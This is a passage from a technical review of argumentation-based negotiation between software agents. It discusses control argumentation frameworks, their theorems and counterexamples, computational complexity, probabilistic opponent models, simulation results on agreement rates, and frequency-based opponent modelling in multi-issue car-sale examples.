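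The receiving agent first adds any control arguments and their attacks to its own theory. If the argument supporting the offer then belongs to at least one extension, the agent accepts the offer. Otherwise it rejects the offer and gives as reasons the arguments it accepts that attack the supporting argument, directly or through a chain of attacks. An agent with no acceptable offer sends the message "nothing". If the other agent's list of offers is also empty, that agent answers "nothing too" and the negotiation ends without a deal.

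In the example, the buyer's agent goes first. It rejects X, so it has nothing to propose. The dealer's agent accepts Y, so it picks the hybrid. In its model of the buyer's agent, X is the only argument for the hybrid. X fails the check on its own, and the solver returns D and F. The dealer's agent sends the offer with X, D and F. The buyer's agent adds D and F to its theory. The theory then has a single stable extension, {X, D, F, K}, so the buyer's agent accepts the hybrid.

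D alone would have been enough. In the buyer's real theory E and K attack each other, so once the recall is answered, X belongs to the extension {X, D, K}. The dealer's agent could not know this, so it also disclosed F to cover another theory the buyer might have had. A guarantee can require extra disclosures like this one, and the previous section showed that disclosing an argument can hurt an agent later.

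The buyer's agent also takes D and F on trust. It can resist a control argument only if its own theory already contains something that attacks that argument. A sender that follows the rules uses only control arguments from its own theory, but the receiver has no other defence against a sender that invents them.

### What the agent learns from a rejection

After a rejection, the proponent moves every uncertain argument and attack in the opponent's stated reasons into the fixed part of its model. For example, if the buyer's agent rejected the hybrid because of E, the dealer's agent would know that the buyer's agent has E and could rule out the completions without it. Dimopoulos and colleagues contrast this with methods that learn from bids, which need several rounds before they learn anything. Their agent can reason about all possible opponents from its first move, which helps when the number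 of rounds is limited.

However, the procedure cannot learn from an objection that the agent did not anticipate. An agent sends an offer only if its argument succeeds in every completion, so a rejection means that the real opponent matches none of them and the model is missing something. Suppose the buyer's agent rejects the hybrid because it is expensive to insure, which the dealer's agent had not considered. The update ignores this objection because it applies only to items already listed as uncertain.

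A configuration that works in every completion still works when some completions are ruled out. The dealer's agent therefore finds the same solution as before and, if it follows the published procedure exactly, makes the same offer again. The buyer's agent rejects it for the same reason, and the exchange repeats endlessly. It would be easy to fix this by having the dealer's agent add the new objection to the fixed part, or by having the protocol forbid repeated moves, as the one by Amgoud and colleagues does.

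The update is more useful in a variant that Dimopoulos and colleagues mention but leave for later work. In this variant, when no configuration works in every completion, the solver looks for one that works in as many as possible. If the dealer's agent did not have F, it could send X with D alone, which works in six of the eight completions. If the buyer's agent rejected this and cited E, the dealer's agent would learn that the buyer's agent has E and trusts it more than K.

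### Four theorems and two counterexamples

The 2021 paper states four results about the method:

1. Optimality: if the agents agree on an offer, neither has an acceptable offer that it ranks higher, in the current state of its theory.
2. Completeness: if there is an offer on which the agents could agree, they will find it.
3. Termination: the negotiation always ends, provided that each agent has at least one acceptable offer when it is the proponent.
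4. Support: the argument behind an agreed offer is accepted in the theory of at least one of the agents.

The fourth follows directly from the receiver's acceptance test. It covers only one of the two agents because the proponent may not itself hold the argument, as with the seller who praises the SUV's smooth ride.

The condition in the third result is necessary. If both agents still have offers on their lists but find none of them acceptable, they send each other "nothing" forever, because only an agent with an empty list can answer "nothing too". The used-car example does not meet the condition at the start, since the buyer's agent has no acceptable offer on its first turn. Even when both agents have acceptable offers, the repeated rejections described above can also make the negotiation go on forever.

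The completeness result fails in a simple case. Suppose one car is for sale and both agents would accept the deal. The dealer's agent suspects that the buyer finds the car too small, and the buyer's agent suspects that the dealer wants to keep it for test drives. Both suspicions are wrong, but neither agent has an argument to answer the objection it suspects. Each agent finds a completion in which the other rejects the deal, so each deletes the offer without proposing it, and the negotiation ends without a sale.

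Dimopoulos and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a model contains no mistakes. Under their definition, the opponent really has every argument in the model, including the uncertain ones. This is an odd assumption, because an agent that could rely on it would have no reason to treat those arguments as uncertain. It also does not save the theorem, which fails in the same way when the uncertain argument is an answer to an objection. Suppose the offer is the electric car:

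| | Buyer's theory | Dealer's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the deal | The car costs little to run | The sale earns a good margin |
| Objection | The price is above the monthly budget | The dealer needs the car for test drives |
| Answer to the objection | The buyer has just had a pay rise | Another electric car arrives this week |

Each agent accepts the deal because its own answer defeats its own objection. Each also knows the other's reason and objection for certain and lists the other's answer as uncertain, and neither model contains mistakes. But neither agent has a control argument. The dealer's agent cannot tell the buyer's agent that the buyer has had a pay rise, because it does not know whether that is true, and the buyer's agent has the same problem with the delivery.

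The dealer's agent considers two completions. The buyer accepts the car in the one that includes the pay rise and rejects it in the other, so the dealer's agent deletes the offer and passes the turn. The buyer's agent does the same. The dealer's agent then sends "nothing", the buyer's agent answers "nothing too", and they miss a deal that both wanted.

The proof goes wrong where it moves from the real opponent to the model. According to the proof, if both agents could agree on an offer, their real theories must contain an acceptable argument for it, so the proponent will find this argument. But the proponent needs an argument that succeeds in every completion of the model, and the real opponent corresponds to only one of them. *Probabilistic Control Argumentation Frameworks* (Gaignier, Dimopoulos and colleagues, 2021), which shares three authors with this paper, acknowledges that an agent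 whose model has no safe configuration "cannot make an offer".

The optimality result is limited because the theorem compares an agreement only with offers that the agents have not yet deleted, and agents can delete offers that they never proposed. Suppose the example also includes a hybrid, which both agents rank second and neither objects to. After both have deleted the electric car, the dealer's agent proposes the hybrid, and the buyer's agent accepts because it has no better offer left. By the theorem, the hybrid is optimal for both agents, even though both preferred the electric car and each would have accepted it if the other had proposed it.

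The result can fail even when no agent has deleted anything. Suppose a buyer prefers the petrol car to the hybrid but has two conflicting reports about whether the city will ban petrol cars. If the reports attack each other, as E and K do, the buyer's agent has one extension with the ban and the hybrid, and another with no ban and the petrol car. If the dealer's agent proposes the hybrid, the buyer's agent accepts at once, because an offer only has to belong to one extension. But the petrol car also belongs to one, so by the paper's definition it is an acceptable offer that the buyer prefers.

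### What a guarantee costs to compute

The number of messages grows only with the number of arguments, according to Dimopoulos and colleagues. Almost all the work is in the search for a configuration, which an agent may have to repeat for every supporting argument of every offer. The 2018 paper placed this problem, for credulous acceptance with stable extensions, somewhere between the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Niskanen, Neugebauer and Järvisalo (2020), in *Controllability of Control Argumentation Frameworks*, proved that it is complete for the third. They also settled the other cases:

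| Extensions | Credulous | Skeptical | Credulous, nothing uncertain | Skeptical, nothing uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Preferred | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Complete | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Grounded | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The credulous problem is at the third level because its formula has three quantifiers. A program has to search for a configuration, test it against every completion, and in each completion search for an extension that contains the target. With stable extensions, the skeptical version is easier to solve, even though the configuration has to meet a stricter condition, because a single extension that omits the target refutes a guarantee, as in the stability test. If nothing about the opponent is uncertain, the credulous problem falls to the first level, because there is only one completion and the program can search for the configuration and the extension together.

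Niskanen and colleagues also timed two methods on 6,520 frameworks built from the test problems of a 2019 competition for argumentation solvers, with a limit of 900 seconds per run. The first method gives the formula directly to a solver for quantified formulas. With stable extensions and credulous acceptance, it averaged a little over one second when nothing was uncertain and about 150 seconds when each ordinary argument had a 20% chance of being uncertain. The second method repeatedly proposes and tests candidates, like the one by Baumeister and colleagues, but it proposes configurations instead of futures. Its average rose from about a tenth of a second to about 300 seconds. Framework size was a poor predictor of running time, which depended more on the kind of problem the framework came from.

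Gaignier and colleagues also tested the original formula on frameworks with much more uncertainty, in which 40% to 45% of the arguments were uncertain and a fifth of the attacks had no known direction. They used 30 frameworks of each size, again with a limit of 900 seconds. The solver finished most of the 9-argument frameworks almost instantly, but it ran out of time on half of those with 16 and all of those with 49. A negotiator with a few dozen arguments and a vague idea of its opponent could therefore wait a long time and might still find that no safe configuration exists.

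### When no configuration is safe

An agent without a safe configuration can lower its standard. *Possible Controllability of Control Argumentation Frameworks* (Mailly, 2020) defines the weaker goal of getting the target accepted in at least one completion. Mailly compares this to the task of a defence lawyer, who only has to show that the client may be innocent, whereas the prosecutor needs something closer to success in every completion. If the dealer's agent had F but not D, it would meet only the weaker standard, since F works in four of the eight completions.

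The weaker standard is much easier to check. With credulous acceptance, the problem is NP-complete for stable, preferred, complete and grounded extensions. The search is the same as in the test for a goal switch, except that the agent runs it on the opponent's theory and counts its own control arguments among those that may come up. If an offer fails this test, the agent has no way to get it accepted under its model of the opponent. Passing is only weak evidence that the offer will be accepted, because one favourable completion among billions is enough to pass.

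Gaignier and colleagues take a middle course and give each uncertain item a probability. The controlling power of a configuration is the total probability of the completions in which it succeeds. In the used-car example, suppose that the buyer's agent has E with probability 1/2, that the recall counts against the car with probability 1/2, and that the three possibilities for the conflict between E and K are equally likely. The chance that the buyer's agent has E and that only E attacks K is then 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, which gives these results:

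| Control arguments used | Controlling power |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 × 5/6 = 42% |
| F | 50% |
| D | 5/6 = 83% |
| D and F | 100% |

A dealer who prefers not to mention the late certificate can now see that leaving out F lowers the offer's chance of success by 17 percentage points. Probabilities also resolve the deadlock over the electric car. If each agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the other can answer its objection, the offer has a 50% chance of success. An agent that proposes the offer instead of deleting it gets the deal.

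Calculating controlling power exactly would mean going through all the completions, so Gaignier and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their program generates random versions of the opponent according to the probabilities and counts how often each configuration succeeds. It solved all but one of the 49-argument frameworks that the exact method had failed to solve, most of them relatively quickly. The exact method was faster on the 9-argument frameworks. In most of the larger frameworks, the best configuration had a high probability of success even though the exact method had found no safe configuration or had run out of time. The same measure lets an agent rank its goals by importance, which is useful when a negotiation covers several issues.

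The agent needs a source for the probabilities, and Gaignier and colleagues assume that they are independent of one another. The original framework has a similar weakness, since it allows every combination of the uncertain items. Suppose the buyer's agent objects to a price, and the dealer's agent knows that the buyer has at least one of two arguments that would defeat the objection, but not which one. The framework still includes a completion in which the buyer has neither, and that impossible completion is enough to rule out a guarantee that the buyer will accept. In Mailly and Rossit's test, impossible futures can make an agent defend a lost offer for too long, but here the impossible completion makes the agent give up an offer that its opponent was certain to accept.

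Newer work restricts which combinations are possible. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) describes frameworks with dependencies between uncertain attacks, for example that at least one attack in a group exists, or that they do not all exist together. A conflict of unknown direction is a simple case of the first rule, because at least one of the two arguments must attack the other. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) places the uncertainty in the rules and premises from which an ASPIC+ program builds arguments. If the dealer's agent is unsure of one fact about the buyer, such as the pay rise, every argument that rests on that fact appears or disappears with it.

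## What simulations show about knowing the opponent

An agent that proposes only what it can guarantee may propose very little. To test such agents, Dimopoulos and colleagues ran more than 25,000 negotiations between pairs of programs with randomly generated arguments. They measured the agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal.

### Having an answer to objections

Both agents in each negotiation had a theory of 40 arguments, six of them practical. A generator added random attacks between the arguments until the theory reached a chosen density, the share of possible attacks that are present. At a density of 0.15, 40 arguments have about 240 attacks, or six per argument, four times as many as in the random frameworks Odekerken used to time the relevance algorithms.

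The two theories had 25%, 50% or 75% of their arguments in common, and each agent's model of the other had one of four levels of uncertainty. Dimopoulos and colleagues ran 50 negotiations for each of the 12 combinations, so a typical result is an average over 600 negotiations between very different pairs of agents.

Agreement was much more common when agents had control arguments. At a density of 0.15 and with four offers, agents without control arguments agreed in 23% of negotiations. The rate rose to 49% when each agent had three control arguments that each attacked about one argument in the opponent model, and to 78% with six that each attacked eight or nine. Agreement was rarer in denser theories. It was also rarer with more offers, because each offer then had fewer of the six practical arguments supporting it.

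Control arguments in the simulations are more powerful than most real arguments. No ordinary argument in the generated theories attacks a control argument, so an agent that receives one has almost nothing to answer it with. The agents without control arguments could give a reason for an offer but could not respond to an objection. The comparison therefore shows that having answers helps, but not that choosing them with a model of the opponent helps. Testing that would require a comparison with an agent that has the same control arguments and sends them all.

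### The price of a guarantee

A second experiment, with six offers and control arguments of moderate strength, varied how much the agents knew about each other. When both agents had complete knowledge, they agreed in 88% of negotiations, and in 96% if they also had three quarters of their arguments in common. The agreement rate fell to 29% at the highest level of uncertainty, where each agent was unsure about half of the arguments and half of the attacks in its model. Averaged over all four levels of uncertainty, the rate was 50% for agents with a quarter of their arguments in common and 85% for those with three quarters in common.

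An agent with a complete model of its opponent finds a working set of control arguments whenever one exists, so 88% is probably close to the most the method can achieve with theories like these. At the highest level of uncertainty, the agents therefore missed about two thirds of the deals they could have made.

The agents missed these deals because they were cautious. The generator gave the opponent every argument and attack that the agent's model listed as uncertain. The agent still looked for arguments that worked in every completion, and 20 uncertain arguments alone give about a million completions. An agent that assumed everything was present would have been right, except perhaps about the direction of some conflicts. The fall from 88% to 29% shows how much agents lose by requiring a guarantee, but these tests can't show how much the guarantee helps, because a bold guess would hardly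 ever have failed.

Dimopoulos and colleagues also compared uncertainty about arguments with uncertainty about attacks, in sets of 100 negotiations, and found that uncertainty about attacks did more harm. However, the two are hard to compare at equal percentages because a theory of this density has six times as many attacks as arguments. Ten per cent uncertainty means four unknown arguments but about 24 unknown attacks.

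In a last set of experiments, the opponent had arguments that the model left out. Even with half as many missing arguments as there were in the model, the agreement rate was between 42% and 78%, depending on the control arguments, compared with 49% to 78% when none were missing. This is encouraging, since a real agent will always overlook something. But the missing arguments were random, so they could attack an objection to an offer as easily as the offer itself. The arguments a buyer keeps back are more likely to be objections.

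Dimopoulos and colleagues reported only whether the agents reached agreement. They did not measure how many rounds the method saves, although they expect it to suit negotiations with a time limit. They also did not measure how much each side gained, so a high agreement rate could include many deals that one agent ranked near the bottom. None of the agents invented control arguments, so the experiments do not show how the method would perform against an opponent that misleads.

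Marey (2016), in *A Framework for Argumentation-Based Agent Negotiation in Uncertain Settings*, recorded the value of the deals and the number of steps as well as whether the agents agreed. Marey studied a different kind of uncertainty, an agent's doubt about its own next move, and measured it with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that move i is the right one. Two equally good moves give an entropy of 1 bit. If one move has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the choice is much easier and the entropy is about 0.47 bits. Marey compared three buyer-seller dialogues with and without this measure. In two further scenarios, Marey paired nine types of agent, differing in how readily they conceded and accepted, with one another. Marey concludes that accounting for uncertainty makes agents negotiate better, but a few chosen scenarios are weaker evidence than a large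 random sample.

### Arguing compared with plain bargaining

Först, Rettinger and Nickles, in *Argumentation- vs. Proposal-based Negotiation*, examined whether agents do better when they give reasons. Two agents play a production game in which each receives a queue of random black and white tokens. Every round, a fixed number of tokens move from the front of the queue into the agent's production unit, which holds one colour at a time. A full set earns a reward, but a token of the wrong colour destroys the tokens already in the unit. The agents can avoid this by swapping tokens.

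In one condition the players exchanged only proposals. In another they could also explain a refusal, for example by stating that they had only four white tokens or did not want four. A bare refusal rules out one deal, but a player who learns that its partner does not want four white tokens can rule out every deal in which the partner receives four. After ten steps, agents that could explain refusals had eliminated over 80% of the deals they had thought possible, compared with less than 20% for agents that exchanged only proposals.

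Först and colleagues ran 100 rounds of each condition with identical sequences of tokens:

| | Proposals only | Proposals and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that ended in agreement | 66 | 79 |
| Average steps per negotiation | 76 | 39 |
| Average number of statements exchanged | 113 | 44 |

Arguing agents also earned more, although both players did best when a trusted mediator who knew everything chose the deal. The time saving is large, but the gain of 13 agreements is less certain. It is only about twice its standard error even if the rounds are assumed to be independent, and they are not, because unused tokens stay in the queue.

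These agents learn about their opponent faster because they are told more, and they believe all of it. Först and colleagues assumed that the agents were honest, but a player that falsely claimed to have only two white tokens could make its partner rule out every deal that required the player to give more than two.

Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues (2010), in *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation*, tested a kind of arguing in which agents ask about each other's goals. In their introductory example, a customer offers $200 to rent a car, but the seller wants $400. The seller asks what the car is for, learns that the customer has to attend a conference in Sydney, and suggests flying instead. They agree on a plane ticket for $250. The seller makes a $100 profit on either product, so neither side has to concede.

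In the simulation, each agent had a goal, four alternative plans for reaching it and an estimate of what the other agent's resources were worth. These estimates were wrong by anything from −70% to +70%. Some agents could only bargain, dropping their current plan and trying the next when bargaining failed. Others could first ask why the partner wanted a resource and suggest a plan that seemed cheaper, and the partner would then correct its estimates. Pasquier and colleagues ran 168,200 negotiations for each of three situations:

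| Situation | Errors in valuing the other's resources | Who benefits | Change in goals reached per 100 negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, one seller | Buyer overestimates | Buyer | 0 |
| One buyer, one seller | Both underestimate | Buyer | +13.4 |
| One buyer, one seller | All combinations | Buyer | +2.2 |
| Both have goals, only one may make suggestions | All combinations | Agent that receives suggestions | +4.2 |
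| Both have goals, only one may make suggestions | All combinations | Agent that makes suggestions | +0.2 |
| Both have goals, both may make suggestions | All combinations | Both agents together | +8.1 |

The gains come from correcting underestimates. A buyer who thinks the seller's goods are worth little will not offer enough, and exchanging bids cannot lead to a deal because no price is acceptable to both. This agrees with Amgoud and Vesic's result that arguing helps when it gives an agent new information.

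A buyer who overestimates the value of the goods gains nothing because the seller accepts the first offer. The agents discuss goals only after bargaining has failed, so nobody tells the buyer that the price was too high. Counting achieved goals also misses this loss, since the buyer does get the goods.

Discussing goals took more messages. Pasquier and colleagues could not prove that honesty is an agent's best policy. An agent might invent a goal or recommend a plan it knows is bad. They found no case in which an agent could work out that it would benefit from such a deception, but they attribute this to the complexity of the model, which makes deception hard both to plan and to rule out.

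### When walking away is better

Both of these studies involve two agents that can deal only with each other. A buyer with several dealers to choose from can skip the argument and try another dealer. In *Is it worth arguing?*, Karunatillake and Jennings simulated 75 agents that needed one another's services. Each agent had one of three skills and a 50-step task, and each step required a particular skill at a particular time. An agent that could not hire a partner in time had to delay its task and pay a penalty.

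When a partner refused an arguing agent's offer, the partner gave a reason (it was busy, or the price was below its minimum) or suggested another time. The agent then improved its offer. An agent that did not argue offered the highest price it could pay and, if refused, went to another partner.

When each agent knew only one possible partner for each skill, total penalties were about £394,000 without arguing and £213,000 with it. The advantage shrank as agents got to know more partners. Once they knew between four and six, agents that never argued did better than agents that always argued. With all 25 partners available for each skill, the results, averaged over 50 runs, were:

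| Strategy | Messages | Total penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one partner, never argue | 14,398 | £254,634 |
| Ask one partner and argue | 21,473 | £216,523 |
| Ask every partner in turn, never argue | 33,837 | £21,689 |
| Ask in turn, argue only with the last | 28,500 | £15,801 |
| Ask in turn, argue only with the first | 38,608 | £14,874 |
| Ask in turn, always argue | 51,425 | £24,919 |

The agents that always argued did worse partly because they persuaded partners to work for low prices. A partner could cancel without charge if another buyer offered more, which often happened because the other buyers were arguing too. Arguing only as a last resort led to 3,545 conflicts on average, compared with 4,731 for arguing every time.

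The penalties exclude the prices the agents paid, so a buyer who argued might have gained by paying less, even though the group had more delays. The study is therefore better evidence of what benefits the group than of what benefits one buyer. In later work, Karunatillake again found that arguing selectively was better than arguing every time, and that arguing helped when agents had imperfect knowledge. Within a single negotiation, arguing early was more efficient than arguing late.

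Karunatillake and Jennings also ran the strategies with partners that could answer only yes or no, without giving reasons or suggesting alternatives. The agents then needed many more messages, especially if they argued every time. An agent that does not know why a partner refused may keep raising its offer when the partner is just busy.

### Giving up an option for good

The closest evidence on the goal switch comes from Pasquier and colleagues, because their agents permanently drop a plan whenever bargaining over it fails. Mailly and Rossit did not test the switch in 2020, and Odekerken's later experiments only measured how long it took to find relevant arguments.

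In most of their negotiations, discussing goals helped or made no difference, but in a few it prevented a deal. They explain how with two agents, A and B, that have three plans each. A deal is possible only if A pursues its third plan while B pursues its own third plan. If they only bargain, they work through their lists together and reach this pair on the third attempt. If they also discuss goals, B suggests after the first failure that A's third plan is cheaper than A had thought. A moves this plan to the top of its list and reconsiders its other plans, while B carries on down its own list:

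| Attempt | Bargaining only | With B's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's first plan, B's first plan: no deal | A's first plan, B's first plan: no deal |
| 2 | A's second plan, B's second plan: no deal | A's third plan, B's second plan: no deal |
| 3 | A's third plan, B's third plan: deal | A's first plan, B's third plan: no deal |
| 4 | | A's second plan, B has none left: no deal |

B's advice was correct, but it put the two agents out of step. Something similar happened on a larger scale when only one agent could make suggestions, its partner undervalued its resources, and it overvalued the partner's. That agent reached its goal 1.8 fewer times per 100 negotiations than it would have by bargaining alone. It ran out of plans while the partner, having updated its estimates, still had some left to try.

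An agent that follows Mailly and Rossit's rule would not drop a plan just because one round of bargaining failed. But two agents that each switch plans for good reasons could still fail to agree if an offer lapses as soon as the agent that made it moves to another. Amgoud and colleagues' protocol avoids this problem because the agents need not propose the same offer at the same time.

Pasquier and colleagues also found the opposite problem, in which an agent never settles. After each suggestion, the agent corrected its estimates and a different plan became the cheapest, until it was cycling through the same plans. The program detected these loops and went back to plain bargaining.

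### Opponent models in persuasion

In a persuasion dialogue, one side tries to convince the other of a claim, with no price or delivery date to trade. Researchers have used such dialogues to study how an agent can predict what its opponent will say next, whereas the method of Dimopoulos and colleagues needs only a model of the opponent's beliefs.

*Arguing Using Opponent Models* (Oren and Norman, 2010) adapts a game-playing algorithm called M\*. Chess programs traditionally use minimax search, which assumes that the opponent will always make the most damaging reply. M\* instead predicts the reply from a model of what the opponent wants and how it judges a position. Suppose a dealer's agent can recommend an electric car for its low running costs or, less persuasively, for its free servicing. A buyer who knows that a new tariff has made the running-cost figures out of date can defeat the first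 argument. Minimax would therefore choose the free servicing, while M\* would choose the running costs if its model indicates that this buyer has not heard about the tariff.

How well an agent chooses depends on how good its model of the opponent is. *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (Rienstra, Thimm and Oren, 2013) compares three kinds of model. In the simplest, the agent treats its model as certain. The second assigns probabilities to several possible models. The third adds virtual arguments, which the agent cannot name but presumes to exist, such as some unknown objection to the hybrid. In simulations, the richer models improved the agent's performance.

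Virtual arguments address the problem of missing arguments, but they work badly for an agent that only makes offers guaranteed to succeed. If the dealer's agent lists an unknown objection as uncertain, it has no control argument to attack that objection, because it does not know what the objection is. The offer will then fail in some completion, so the agent will never propose it. An agent that maximises its chance of success, as in the method by Gaignier and colleagues, can account for the risk and still make the offer.

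That method needs probabilities, and past dialogues are one source of them. In *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues* (Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues, 2013), an agent records which arguments its opponents used and which ones they used next in the same line of dispute. In the paper's example, someone recommends an Indian restaurant because a chef praised it in the newspaper, and defends the chef's opinion by mentioning the chef's national award. If another person later cites the same article, it is reasonable to expect that this person knows about the award too.

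The agent keeps a graph of such links. The weight of the link from argument A to argument B is the share of the opponents who used A that went on to use B:

w(A, B) = (opponents who used A and then B) / (opponents who used A)

Suppose 70% of the buyers who mentioned the recall later argued that the car's history would lower its resale value, as did 40% of those who complained about the papers. If a new buyer mentions the recall and complains about the papers, the dealer's agent estimates the probability that this buyer also knows the resale argument as 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.82. The agent can then prepare an answer before the buyer makes that argument.

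Hadjinikolis and colleagues point out that the estimates are poor at first. After one dialogue, every link has a weight of 1, because the only opponent who used the first argument also used the second. The weights don't mean much until the agent has talked to many different opponents. The researchers also assume that people believe what they say.

Hadjinikolis and colleagues note that adding up many overlapping links exactly takes exponential time, so they estimate the result by random sampling. An agent that looks only one step ahead and treats the links as independent, as in the calculation above, can instead compute the probability as 1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.4), which also gives 0.82 and takes one more multiplication for each additional link. Sampling becomes useful when the agent follows longer chains of arguments. Their experiments test how well the sampling works, but not whether an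 agent with a better forecast wins more debates.

Human opponents are also difficult to model because people typically do not choose their arguments optimally. A program that expects the best possible reply may prepare for objections that a person would never raise and miss weaker ones that many people do raise. Some developers of persuasion software have therefore built their models from crowdsourced data about what people believe and tested the models with human participants.

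## Negotiating several issues at once

In most of the examples so far, an offer is a single item such as the petrol car, and an argument supports the whole of it. Most sales have several parts. Fossey, Mailly and Moraitis (2025), in *Argument-based Multi-Issue Negotiation*, use a car sale with three issues:

- colour: blue, red or green
- price: $10,000, $10,500 or $11,000
- delivery: in one, two, three, four or five months

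A deal needs one value for each issue, so there are 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 possible packages.

### Good reasons do not set priorities

Suppose the buyer has one good argument each for a blue car, a price of $10,000 and delivery in one month, and the dealer has equally good arguments for red, $11,000 and five months. Two arguments attack each other only if they support different values of the same issue. The six arguments therefore form three separate ties, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 stable extensions, one for each way of sharing out the three issues. The graph doesn't show whether an extension in which the buyer wins on price and gives way on delivery is better than one in which the reverse happens. To choose between them, an agent has to know how much a month's delay is worth in dollars.

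A designer could instead treat each package as one offer and apply the methods of the earlier sections. Every package would then need its own argument, which would attack the other 44, and an objection to delivery in one month would have to attack nine of the 45 arguments. With ten issues of five values each, there would be almost ten million packages. A goal switch would also move the agent down its own ranking without regard to which concessions the other side values most. Kakas and Moraitis's seller exchanged a low price for late delivery, but only because its rules already allowed that exchange.

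Fossey and colleagues know of no method that chooses the values in a multi-issue negotiation using arguments alone. They found one similar hybrid, from 2013, which used utilities to represent preferences and arguments to support offers. Its agents revealed their utilities to each other whenever they disagreed, which Fossey and colleagues consider unrealistic.

### Utilities choose the package

In their own method, each agent scores a package with the weighted sum from the first section:

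U(o) = Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(vᵢ)

Here uᵢ(vᵢ) is the score of the package's value for issue i. The paper gives no weights for the car, so the numbers below are illustrative.

| Issue | Buyer's weight | Buyer's scores | Dealer's weight | Dealer's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.5 | $10,000: 1, $10,500: 0.5, $11,000: 0 | 0.3 | the reverse |
| Delivery | 0.4 | one month: 1, then 0.25 less per month | 0.6 | the reverse |
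| Colour | 0.1 | blue: 1, green: 0.5, red: 0 | 0.1 | the reverse |

If the two sides split every difference, they agree on a green car for $10,500 in three months, which is worth 0.5 to each. A blue car for $10,000 in five months is worth 0.6 to each, because the buyer cares most about price and the dealer about delivery.

Each agent starts by asking for a lot and lowers its target as time passes:

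U_target(t) = 1 − (1 − U_min) · t^(1/e)

U_min is the lowest target, e controls how quickly the target falls, and t is the number of offers the agent has sent divided by the maximum number. Suppose the buyer's agent has U_min = 0.4 and has sent four of its eight offers, so t = 0.5. If e = 1, the target falls at a constant rate and is now 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. With e = 0.5 the target is still 0.85, while with e = 2 it has already fallen to about 0.58. The agent lowers its target because time is running out, even if nobody has refuted anything, whereas in Mailly and Rossit's goal switch an agent gives up its favourite because no argument can save it.

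Three packages give the buyer exactly 0.70: red for $10,000 in three months, blue for $10,000 in four months, and green for $10,500 in one month. The agent proposes the one it thinks the dealer will like best.

By the published definition, a package qualifies only if its score equals the target exactly, so when there are few packages, none may qualify. All 45 packages in the example have scores that are multiples of 0.05. With e = 0.5, the agent's targets on its second, third and fourth turns are 0.99, 0.96 and 0.92, which no package matches. The procedure moves to the next target until a package matches, so an agent that is supposed to concede slowly would drop from 1 to 0.85 on its second turn. A working program needs some tolerance, such as taking the package with the nearest score above the target.

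### Reading priorities from bids

To guess what the dealer would like, the buyer's agent uses a frequency model, which estimates the dealer's weights and scores by counting what appears in the dealer's bids. The idea is that a negotiator makes its best bids first and gives way first on the issues it cares least about. Suppose the dealer has made four bids:

| Bid | Price | Delivery | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
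| 1 | $11,000 | five months | red |
| 2 | $11,000 | five months | green |
| 3 | $10,500 | five months | red |
| 4 | $10,500 | five months | green |

The model starts with a weight of 1/3 for each issue. After each bid, it adds a small amount ε to the weight of every issue whose value has not changed, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Only the colour changed between the first two bids. With ε = 0.1, price and delivery rise to 0.433 and colour stays at 0.333. Dividing by the total of 1.2 gives 0.36 each for price and delivery and 0.28 for colour. After all four bids, the estimates are 0.43 for delivery, 0.36 for price and 0.21 for colour. The true weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the model ranks the issues correctly.

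For the scores, Fossey and colleagues use a formula from Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix (2017), in *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation*:

uᵢ(j) = (1 + n_j)^γ / max_k (1 + n_k)^γ

Here n_j is the number of bids that contained value j, and the denominator is the largest result for any value of the same issue. An exponent γ below 1 keeps a value that the opponent repeats many times from dwarfing the others. With γ = 1, five months scores 5/5 = 1 and every other delivery date scores 1/5 = 0.2. The agent can now rate its three candidates:

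| Package | Worth to the buyer | Estimated worth to the dealer | True worth to the dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, $10,000, three months | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Blue, $10,000, four months | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Green, $10,500, one month | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The agent proposes the green car, which is the worst of the three for the dealer. It has inferred that delivery matters most, but the dealer has only asked for five months. The model counts requests and treats dates as unrelated labels, so it gives one month and four months the same score. Tunalı and colleagues mention a Bayesian method by Hindriks and Tykhonov that guesses how scores change across each issue's values, such as rising or falling steadily. That method could infer that a dealer who wants five months would rather have four than one. Fossey and colleagues chose a frequency model but note that a designer could replace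 it with a Bayesian one.

Tunalı and colleagues report that frequency models tend to beat Bayesian models in practice, partly because they assume less about the opponent and partly because they are quick to compute, which leaves an agent more time to explore offers. They can still go badly wrong when an opponent repeats its bids. If the dealer sends its fourth bid again, no issue has changed, so all three weights gain 0.1 and the estimates move from 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21 to 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24. With enough repetition they all approach 1/3, even if the dealer cares more about some issues than others, and the agent loses what it had learned.

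Tunalı and colleagues therefore compared blocks of bids instead of single bids. Their model raises the weight of an issue only if the issue's values have the same distribution in two successive blocks and the opponent seems to have conceded on another issue. The increases shrink as the deadline approaches, because many agents eventually concede on important issues too.

They tested both models in 3,200 negotiations, with five kinds of opponent and eight subjects ranging from laptops to travel. They measured accuracy by the rank correlation between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 if the order is exactly right and −1 if it is reversed. Depending on the subject, the older model averaged between 0.21 and 0.59, and the new one between 0.35 and 0.96.

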